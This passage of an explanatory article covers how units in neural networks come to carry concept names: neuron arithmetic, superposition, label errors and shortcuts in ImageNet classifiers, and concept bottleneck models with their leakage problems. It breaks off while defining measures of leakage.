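# Named neurons: units labelled by design, units found after training, and features extracted with sparse autoencoders

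## What a neuron is and what a name for it claims

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small calculations, each of which turns a list of numbers into a single number. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each category. A language model takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Engineers choose the layout of the calculations. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside them, often billions, until the outputs fit a large body of examples, but it doesn't label the network's parts.

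People attach concept names to parts of a neural network in three ways. Designers can decide before training that one number will stand for "red wing" and train the network accordingly. Researchers can look through a trained network and find a number that rises when the input is French text. Or they can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a longer list of numbers, and then name the entries. Here, "unit" means any single number that a network computes and that can be named, so it covers all three cases.

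### Weighted sums and nonlinearities

Most of the literature concerns one kind of unit, the neuron. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight set in training, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One of the simplest such functions, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example in which the previous layer produces 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the neuron's activation on that input is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

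Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is high enough, but they differ on the threshold. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts any positive value. Feucht and Bau describe some work on image networks that counts only the top 1% of a unit's values.

Neurons between the input and the output layer make up the hidden layers. The training task gives each output unit a meaning from the start. For example, training raises the activation of a scene classifier's "ski resort" unit on pictures of ski resorts. Hidden neurons have no assigned meaning unless a designer adds one. In image networks, "neuron" usually refers to a filter, one set of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture, so its activation is a map rather than a single number.

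The nonlinearity also gives us a reason to ask what each neuron means individually. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a thought experiment. Suppose a layer's numbers pass to the next layer through weighted sums alone. An engineer could apply any invertible linear transformation to those numbers and undo it in the next layer's weights. Every number could change while the network behaved identically, so it would be pointless to ask what the third number means. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the same transformation would change the output. The paper reserves the word "neuron" for numbers that a nonlinearity singles out in this way.

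### The neuron in a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, contain the neurons and work on one token at a time.

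Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, set out the arithmetic for a single neuron. In simplified notation, where x is the residual stream (which the network rescales before the neuron's weights apply), w is the neuron's list of input weights and σ is the nonlinearity:

a = σ(w · x)

x becomes x + a v

Training fixes the neuron's output vector v, and only the activation a changes from one input to the next. A transformer neuron's only effect is therefore to add a multiple of v to the residual stream. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 768 numbers in its residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers, or 36,864 neurons in all.

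Newer models such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma use a more complicated formula for a. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes their neurons as computing two weighted sums. The neuron passes the first through a nonlinearity, so that it acts as a gate, and multiplies the result by the second. The second sum can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. The rule that a neuron fires when its activation is positive therefore fits these models badly.

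We can partly work out from the weights how adding v changes the prediction. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary*, use the fact that the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the residual stream with that token's vector e. Adding a × v to the stream, where a is the activation, multiplies the token's unnormalized probability by exp(a × (e · v)). If e · v is 2 and the activation is 0.5, the factor is about 2.7. If e · v is −2, the unnormalized probability is divided by the same factor. Sorting the vocabulary by e · v therefore shows which tokens the neuron promotes. One such list from GPT-2 has drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar and sushi near the top.

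Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of sampled output vectors. In GPT-2, the students could assign 37% of the tokens to some concept, against 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. That is a real difference, but most of the tokens were left without a concept, and the students found patterns even in the random vectors. The token lists also show only a neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers, which take the altered residual stream as input.

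### Directions, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A concept can correspond to a direction rather than a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination (a weighted sum) of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the special case in which all the other coefficients are zero. The best-known directions come from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The residual stream has no nonlinearity acting on its separate entries, so researchers look for directions when they look for concepts there.

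Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated concepts are polysemantic. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier, which fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that drive the neuron as high as possible and found whiskers, furry legs and car fronts as separate items. They therefore rejected the explanation that it responds to a shared visual property, such as a pair of round shiny things. They contrast it with another InceptionV1 neuron that fires on dog heads facing either way, which are different cases of one concept. Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to understand, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 possible connections between meanings.

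*Zoom In* also proposed that they exist because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. In one layer of InceptionV1, for example, a neuron detects cars by their windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. A network has room for the extra concepts because, although a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

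Elhage and colleagues produced the effect on purpose in *Toy Models*. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features, of unequal importance, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, and a ReLU with a small negative offset can remove this. The method works as long as features rarely occur together.

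So superposition can happen, but that doesn't show that it explains polysemantic neurons in large trained networks. The 2022 paper said of its results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition guarantees polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur without it. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues from the pigeonhole principle. But a layer could represent just ten concepts with a thousand neurons and still have polysemantic ones, if the ten directions didn't line up with individual neurons.

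In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the original proponents of superposition, reversed his position. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and blames flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools for looking at neurons. He reports that with later architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. If so, a shortage of neurons was probably not the problem in that layer, because the improved model had no more of them. His claim that language models are much the same is more contested, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenged it within weeks. How many neurons in language models are polysemantic remains in dispute, and superposition is best treated as a hypothesis.

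### Two orders of work

Researchers can name a unit before or after training it. In the first case, they pick a concept, collect labelled examples, and train a unit to match the labels. In the second, training produces a unit without a concept chosen for it, and someone then looks for words that describe it. Features from sparse autoencoders are named this second way, because researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts it should extract. Searching a trained network for its "French neuron" is a mixed case, because the researcher starts with a concept but looks for it among existing units, which the search doesn't change.

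*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes finding the roles of given components from finding components for given roles, and treats models that are interpretable by design as a separate area of research.

Whether a unit is named before or after training matters because the likely mistakes differ. A designer who trains a unit on the label "red wing" knows what the name is supposed to mean, but the unit may instead have learned something that tends to accompany red wings in the training pictures. Someone who names an existing unit has no intended meaning to check it against. The unit may track a property that has no short name, and the namer may choose the closest familiar word. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want every such description treated as a hypothesis until tests support it, and they complain that the field has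 often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

### Four claims in one name

Calling a unit "French" can mean up to four different things:

- Recall. The unit fires when the concept is present. Measured as a number, recall is the share of French tokens on which it fires.
- Precision. The unit fires on little else. Precision is the share of its firings that fall on French tokens.
- Effect. When the unit fires, it pushes the output the way the name suggests, for instance by making French words more likely.
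- Use. The network relies on the unit, so that removing it damages the network's handling of French.

Recall and precision concern which inputs make a unit fire, while effect and use concern what happens after it fires. A unit can do well on one pair and badly on the other. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* identifies a class of "depletion" neurons, which subtract from the residual stream the same direction that opens their gate. A depletion neuron that fired on every French token and only on French tokens would have perfect recall and precision, but it would erase part of the signal for French.

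A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, shows a different mismatch. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it promotes the token "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what makes it fire, but what it adds has one plain name, "John", which an automated description of its firing did not mention. Its activation is negative in these cases, so a researcher who looked only at positive values would have missed them.

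A unit's effect is easy to confuse with its use. Researchers test effect by increasing a unit's activation and watching the output. Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by amplifying just ten output vectors. Researchers test use by removing the unit. In one scene classifier that Feucht and Bau discuss, setting a single "snow" unit to zero lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Removing a unit that has the right effect can still make no difference, because other units do the same job. This seems to be common for facts in language models, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

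Few names come with evidence on all four points. *Zoom In* is unusually thorough about the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Its evidence includes responses to natural images and to synthetic curves at controlled angles, and the finding that later neurons for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors in the expected way. Olah and colleagues still concede that they cannot fully rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus. Work on language models mostly tests what activates a unit, and much less often what the unit does. In Feldhus and Kopf's table of evaluation methods, ten studies check a description by having a language model use it to predict the unit's activations, and three check it by intervening on the unit.

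### Precision and the base rate

Informal inspection is most likely to be wrong about precision, because precision depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a unit named "French" fires on 90% of French tokens and 1% of all other tokens. In a text of 100,000 tokens, of which 1% are French, it fires on 900 of the 1,000 French tokens and 990 of the 99,000 others. Only 900 of its 1,890 firings, or about 48%, are on French tokens.

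In general, if r is the recall, f the rate of firing on everything else and p the share of the text that belongs to the concept:

precision = r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

Keeping r at 90% and f at 1% and changing only the text gives the following.

| Share of French in the text | Share of firings that are French |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |

On a test set with equal amounts of French and English, the unit has a precision of nearly 99%, but that figure does not apply to ordinary text. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. On the text with 1% French, the unit is right for 98.9% of tokens, but a unit that never fired would be right for 99%.

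Reaching 90% precision on that text would require a false-firing rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the current rate. Raising the threshold for firing may achieve this if the unit's activations on French are stronger than its mistaken ones, though it would lower recall somewhat. The same difference in strength explains why a list of top-activating examples, the inputs on which a unit reaches its highest values, can mislead. All twenty entries may be French while the 990 mistaken firings have lower values and don't appear in the list.

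## Units named before training: hand-wired nodes and class outputs

Designers can be most confident in a unit's name when they set its connections by hand. In *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) hand-wired a model of reading to explain why people who glimpse a word identify its letters more accurately than letters shown alone. The network, which is not trained, has nodes (units) for the line segments that make up capital letters, for each letter in each of four positions, and for 1,179 common four-letter words.

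The two psychologists connected the letter nodes to the word nodes. A connection has a weight of 0.07 if the word has that letter in that position, and −0.04 if it doesn't. They searched by trial and error for weights that reproduced the results of experiments on people, but the sign of each weight depends only on spelling. The label "work" fits its node because the node's positive connections from the letter level come from W in first place, O in second, R in third and K in fourth.

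A word node can become active when its word is absent. If exactly one letter is fully active in each position, the node for a word that matches all four letters receives 4 × 0.07 = 0.28, and the node for a word that matches three receives 3 × 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.17. The made-up word MAVE therefore excites the node for "have". McClelland and Rumelhart wanted this, because people also read letters well in pronounceable non-words. Competition between word nodes usually suppresses the weaker ones. In one simulation, the network received W, O, R and a partly hidden last letter that could have been K or R. The activation of the node for "word" rose at first, then fell below its resting level as that of the node for "work" climbed to 0.8.

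Designers can wire a word unit by hand because the word's spelling determines its connections. Nobody can write down which pixels make a hummingbird, so the designers of an image classifier name only its outputs, one per class, and let training set the weights.

### How training ties an output to a label

Let φ(x) be the list of activations in the last hidden layer for picture x. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the classifier's score for class k, called its logit, as a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant:

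z_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for a picture with label y is

L = −log p_y

Suppose there are three classes, and a picture gets logits of 4 for "hummingbird", 2 for "bee" and 0 for "koala". The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the label is "hummingbird", the loss is 0.14. If it is "bee", the loss is 2.14, and training changes the weights more.

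The slope of the loss with respect to z_k is p_k − 1 for the labelled class and p_k for every other class, so each training step pushes the labelled class's logit up and all the others down. Training doesn't use the meaning of the word "hummingbird", so swapping the labels "hummingbird" and "koala" throughout the dataset would only swap the two outputs. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when p_k equals the share of pictures like x that carry label k. A full name for the output would be something like "how likely the annotators were to label this picture hummingbird". People shorten that to "hummingbird", which can mislead in three ways.

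### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Most of the evidence concerns ImageNet-1k, a 2012 dataset with 1,000 classes, more than a million training pictures, and 50,000 validation pictures that researchers usually use to test their models. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the dataset was made. Its makers collected pictures from the web for categories in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. They then showed paid online workers each picture with the definition of the proposed label, but no alternative labels, and asked whether the object was there.

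Some class names consequently don't match many of their pictures. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the class includes wild cats from the Americas and many tigers. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on the training pictures, and it classified 23.8% of those labelled "tiger cat" as tigers. Only one of the 50 validation pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" shows that species, and 80% show domestic ferrets. All the validation pictures labelled "canoe" show kayaks. When the researchers gave OpenCLIP the word "kayak" instead of "canoe", its accuracy on that class rose from 48% to 100%.

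The most thorough audit so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), for which seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set with help from model suggestions. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of all pictures show objects from more than one class, so a single label leaves something out.

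If an output tracks labels as annotators applied them, it should reproduce some of their mistakes, and there is some evidence that this happens. Correcting the labels raised the measured accuracy of general-purpose multimodal language models by 5 to 6 percentage points, but that of classifiers trained on ImageNet labels by at most 1.2. EVA-02, the most accurate model in the comparison, gained 0.05. For 4,150 pictures that do show an ImageNet object, the annotators who corrected the labels rejected the original one. EVA-02 gave an answer they accepted on about 34% of these pictures, and its accuracy on the original labels implies that it gave the rejected label on at least 33%. That is far more often than chance would produce with 1,000 classes, though a model could make some of the same mistakes without having learned them from the labels.

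The 12% shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of the dataset. Earlier audits found that between 11% and 22% of pictures needed several labels. Volkov and colleagues found 33.3%, largely because they began by labelling every object they could find. They also make no claim about the training set, which shaped the outputs. Classes such as "laptop" and "notebook" have overlapping definitions, so no amount of care would produce a correct label.

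### Shortcuts

A class output can respond to the wrong thing even when its training labels are correct. In ImageNet's training images, hummingbird feeders appear only under the label "hummingbird", so a feeder is strong evidence for that label, and a network can lower its cross-entropy loss by using it.

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes for such shortcuts. They split each class's logit into components that vary independently across its training pictures, and then generated an image to maximize each component. A person looked at ten components per class and marked those that showed something other than the named object, which took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person's check, 322 shortcuts in 233 classes remained. The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained the shortcut without the object. Four different classifiers labelled feeders without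 birds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus plants as "koala". They also labelled bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the classes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) located the same three shortcuts inside a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

To compare models, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 shortcuts. They scored each model by the chance that it gives the class a higher probability for a genuine picture of that class than for a picture with only the shortcut. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. In their main comparison, three ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k alone scored between 0.80 and 0.88, and models that had first trained on larger datasets scored between 0.88 and 0.92. These scores don't measure how often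 shortcuts cause errors in everyday use, because the researchers kept only photographs that had fooled at least two of four classifiers.

They also removed the shortcut components from the logits of one classifier. Its score rose from 0.63 to 0.76, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Some of the correct answers it lost had relied on the shortcuts, since in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam" the object is often entirely outside the cropped test picture.

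Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured the influence of the background more directly. They cut out the labelled object, filled the hole, and pasted the object back smaller, either on its own background or on one from a random picture. The table gives accuracy in percent for a centred object covering a sixteenth of the picture.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Small object, own background | Small object, random background |
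|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9 | 59.6 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 45.8 | 11.8 |
| CoAtNet | 83.6 | 40.8 | 5.3 |
| Hiera | 84.5 | 49.5 | 4.6 |
| MViTv2 | 83.8 | 41.4 | 5.4 |

The object is equally small in the last two columns, so the difference between them comes from the background. Small objects can still be recognized. After Fatima and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on an even mix of sizes, positions and backgrounds, it reached 62.3% on the objects' own backgrounds and 54.6% on random ones.

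More recent work also finds that a class output can respond to things other than the object it is named for. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, covered the object in each validation picture and applied the classifier's output weights separately to each cell of its last feature grid. In 24.6% to 37.9% of pictures, depending on the model, the hidden object's class still scored highest in at least one background cell. A single cell was enough for a picture to count, and the blank patch may itself disturb the network, so these figures measure traces of context, not wrong answers. *UNBOX* (2026), which searches for descriptions of what raises a given output, found that the "space bar" output responds to typing scenes whether or not the key is visible. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that, for several sports classes, models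 concentrate on the person instead of the ball or racket.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so a standard classifier cannot output "none of these". When a picture belongs to none of its classes, the classifier can at best spread the probability thinly across them, but it often concentrates the probability on one or a few.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason for the high confidence. A network built from ReLU neurons divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If you keep moving outward in one direction, you end up in a region that goes on forever, where the gap between the top logit and the next normally grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes,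 a gap of 2 gives the top class a probability of 88%, and a gap of 20 gives it more than 99.9999%. However, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that pixels have a limited range, which rules out arbitrarily high confidence on images. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how classifiers behave on unfamiliar photographs.

One test set, ImageNet-O, contains objects from outside the 1,000 classes. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), models consistently assign them to an ImageNet class with high confidence. Another, ImageNet-A, contains photographs of familiar classes that are unusually hard to classify. Karjauv's five models score 78% to 85% on ordinary validation pictures but only 3.8% to 23.3% on ImageNet-A. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of its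 7,500 pictures are mislabelled, but label errors would have to be far more common to explain a drop of more than 60 points.

Both sets consist of pictures chosen because they had fooled a classifier, so the results exaggerate the problem. A fairer test uses the 410 validation pictures in which the only labelled object is a toy, drawing or other stylized version. On these, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a standard classifier, falls from 88.8% to 79.0%.

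Researchers have built detectors to flag unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the output. *In or Out?* (2023) found that many work better than earlier tests had suggested, because those tests included pictures that did show ImageNet objects. But most detectors were unreliable with some classifiers, and many pairings of detector and classifier failed even simple checks. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain why the top probability alone is a limited warning sign. In a network with 768 activations in its last hidden layer, small changes in 767 independent directions leave that probability almost unchanged. They combined it with a measure of how far the picture lies from training pictures of the predicted class. The combination ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as the probability alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, with the largest gains on natural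 photographs unlike the training set.

### The token outputs of a language model

A language model ends with the same calculation, a softmax over its token outputs followed by a cross-entropy loss. The label is the token that comes next in the training text. No annotator chooses it, so in that sense it cannot be wrong, even if the writer misspelt the word.

The output for "John" therefore has an exact name, but the name refers to a word rather than a person. The output should rise just before "John" in both "Elton John" and "John the Ripper", and stay low where a text about a man called John continues with "he" or "Mr Smith". It would therefore detect any particular John with poor recall and precision, even in a model that predicted text perfectly. It also concerns the next token rather than the text so far, so it can be fairly high after "My brother's name is" although no John has appeared.

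Shortcuts also differ in a language model. It may raise the probability of "John" because the name occurred a page earlier or because the style is biblical. Both are legitimate evidence about the next word, whereas a bird feeder is poor evidence that a picture contains a bird. These cues mislead only when someone reads the output as a claim about who is being discussed.

### What the designers fix and what they must measure

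Training a labelled output settles two of the four claims a unit's name can imply, the two about what happens after the unit fires. Raising the "hummingbird" output makes the classifier answer "hummingbird", because the answer is read directly from the outputs. Since the designers' intended label for each class output is known, researchers can use these labels to check methods for naming hidden units.

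Recall and precision still have to be measured, and the results depend on the test pictures. An ordinary test set contains few feeders without birds, so a bird output can score well on it while also responding to feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that monitoring test accuracy can't reveal this kind of error. Finding it requires pictures that show the object and the things that usually accompany it separately. The same applies to labelled concept units that designers put inside the hidden layers.

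## Hidden units trained on concept labels

Designers can train named hidden units the same way they train class outputs, by giving them labels to match. A radiologist grading a knee X-ray looks for bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones, and a birdwatcher looks at wing colour and beak shape. If a dataset records such properties for every picture, training can tie one hidden unit to each of them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that first predicts these concepts and then predicts the final label from them alone. Researchers had tried this approach since at least 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than the early versions.

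### From picture to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, takes a picture x and computes k numbers, one per concept. The second, f, takes only those k numbers and predicts the label:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and adding a second loss. The usual task loss measures how far the final prediction is from the right answer, and the added concept loss measures how far each unit is from its concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−u)) turns the unit's raw value u into a probability, and the concept loss is the cross-entropy, as for class outputs.

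The two losses can be combined in three ways:

- Independent training. g learns to predict the concepts from pictures, while f learns to predict the label from the true concept labels. f receives g's predictions only once the model is in use.
- Sequential training. g learns first, in the same way. f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- Joint training. g and f learn together, and training minimizes the task loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses.

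The designer chooses λ. If λ is close to zero, joint training becomes ordinary training, and the units no longer have to match their names. If λ is very large, the result resembles sequential training.

### The bird and knee experiments

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two datasets. One has 36,369 knee X-rays, which radiologists graded for arthritis on a four-level scale and for ten properties such as bone spurs. The other, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as "has a red wing". The knee errors below are root mean squared errors in grades, and the bird errors are the share of photographs given the wrong species.

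| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network without concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of them to match the ordinary network. On the bird images, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods.

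The units also matched their labels well. The bird units were wrong on about 3% of concept labels. Koh and colleagues compared them with linear probes, which are weighted sums of an ordinary network's activations, fitted after training to predict each concept. The probes were wrong on 9%. Both error rates make the predictions look better than they are, because most attributes are absent from any one bird, so guessing "absent" is usually right. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the units scored 0.92 and the probes 0.77.

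The bird labels make the units' names less reliable. Because annotators often disagreed, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow received the label "black wing". All photographs of a species therefore carry the same 112 labels, even when the wing is out of sight. A network that recognized the species from its beak could predict "black wing" correctly every time, and the concept loss would not train it to use the wing instead.

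Even so, concept labels can weaken some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and then swapped the backgrounds in the test pictures. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the species wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds during training and no single background predicts it well. The units still got about 7% of concept labels wrong instead of 3%.

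### Correcting a unit by hand

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the bone spur unit's value, and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the recorded ones. In the knee task, replacing two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were replaced, the independent model improved the most because its f had been trained on recorded values.

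In the sequential and joint models for the bird task, f takes each unit's raw value as input, and no finite raw value corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore corrected a unit by setting it to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. They also corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several of these groups.

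These edits test whether a unit has the effect its name suggests, and a unit can fail the test. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 in the joint knee model, giving it the true concept values slightly increased its error. The second part of the model, f, had evidently learned to use something other than the named concepts. In another variant, they replaced f with a single linear layer. Accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. So good predictions of both concepts and labels don't guarantee that a correction will work.

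People also make mistakes when they correct a model. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such mistakes in *Measuring What Matters*, using pictures of invented robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents". They wrote the rule that decides the type, so they knew which concepts mattered. A standard bottleneck with the right concepts classified 84.5% of robots correctly, and setting every uncertain concept to its true value raised this to 92.0%. With a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, accuracy reached 88.6% after at most one correction per robot, but only 86.0% when the expert answered for every uncertain concept.

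### Other sources of concept labels

Koh's method needs a label for every concept on every training picture, which is expensive. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, takes its concept examples from separate datasets, so the pictures for the main task need no concept labels. It rotates the axes of a hidden layer so that the examples of each concept line up with one axis.

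Label-free bottlenecks use no human concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes the best-known version, by Oikarinen and colleagues. A language model proposes a list of concepts for the task. CLIP, a picture-and-text model like OpenCLIP, then scores how well each concept fits each training picture, and the concept units learn to reproduce those scores. The units' names are therefore only as accurate as CLIP's scores for individual pictures, which can be poor. Designers have also put concept layers inside large language models.

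Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a more basic fault in many label-free designs. An existing image network supplies a list of activations h. One layer of weights, W_c, turns h into concept units, and another, W_f, turns the concept units into class scores:

scores = W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h

With no nonlinearity between the two layers, the second can undo whatever the first does, as in the thought experiment from *Toy Models*. The class scores are the same whatever the concepts are, as long as the concept layer is wide enough to preserve the information in h that the classifier needs. Tapli and colleagues gave such a model random strings of letters as concepts, and it still classified more than 85% of pictures correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Terms from Roman law worked just as well. Tapli and colleagues fix this by adding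 a ReLU to the layers that compute the concept units, which stops the two layers from merging into one.

### How a "red wing" unit can reveal the species

Leakage occurs when a concept unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Random strings are an extreme case, but leakage can also occur in a unit that predicts its concept perfectly.

Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have red wings. The "red wing" unit outputs 0.95 for every picture of A and 0.75 for every picture of B. With a threshold of 0.5 it is right every time, so its concept accuracy is 100%. The concept label is the same for both species, so a classifier that received only the label would have to guess between them. But the next layer receives the number. If a is the unit's output, that layer can compute

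z = 20 (a − 0.85)

This gives 2 for A and −2 for B. After a sigmoid, the model assigns a probability of 88% to the correct species in both cases.

Joint training encourages this arrangement. Lowering the output for B from 0.95 to 0.75 raises the concept loss by 0.24 on pictures of B, or 0.12 on average. If no other unit separates the species, the task loss falls from 0.69, the loss for guessing, to 0.13. The total loss therefore falls even with λ at 1. With λ at 0.01, the value that Koh and colleagues used for the birds, the rise in concept loss adds almost nothing to the total. Sequential training doesn't encourage the arrangement, because g never receives the task loss. However, B's wings might be a duller red, and f could still learn to use the resulting difference in g's output.

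A lower output for a duller wing is not a mistake in itself, but a person who reads "red wing: present" for both birds cannot see why the model gives two different answers. Correcting the unit can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a user looks at a picture of B, confirms that the wing is red and sets the unit to 1, z becomes 3 and the model switches from B to A, which it now gives a probability of 95%.

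Researchers reported both kinds of problem in 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues examined which parts of a picture influence each concept unit and concluded that the concepts "do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in input space". They used the same datasets and values of λ as Koh, and acknowledged that their results depend heavily on λ. The finding is not surprising for the birds, because every photograph of a species had identical labels. It also concerns a different fault from leakage. A unit that infers a red wing from the beak is using the wrong evidence, but if it outputs the same number for A and B, nobody can tell from that number which one is in the picture.

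According to Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that when concept units pass on continuous values, the next layer can exploit leaked information about other concepts or the label.

### Measuring leakage

Two current measures use mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C_i be the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i the value of its unit, and Y the answer to the task.

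Concept-task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

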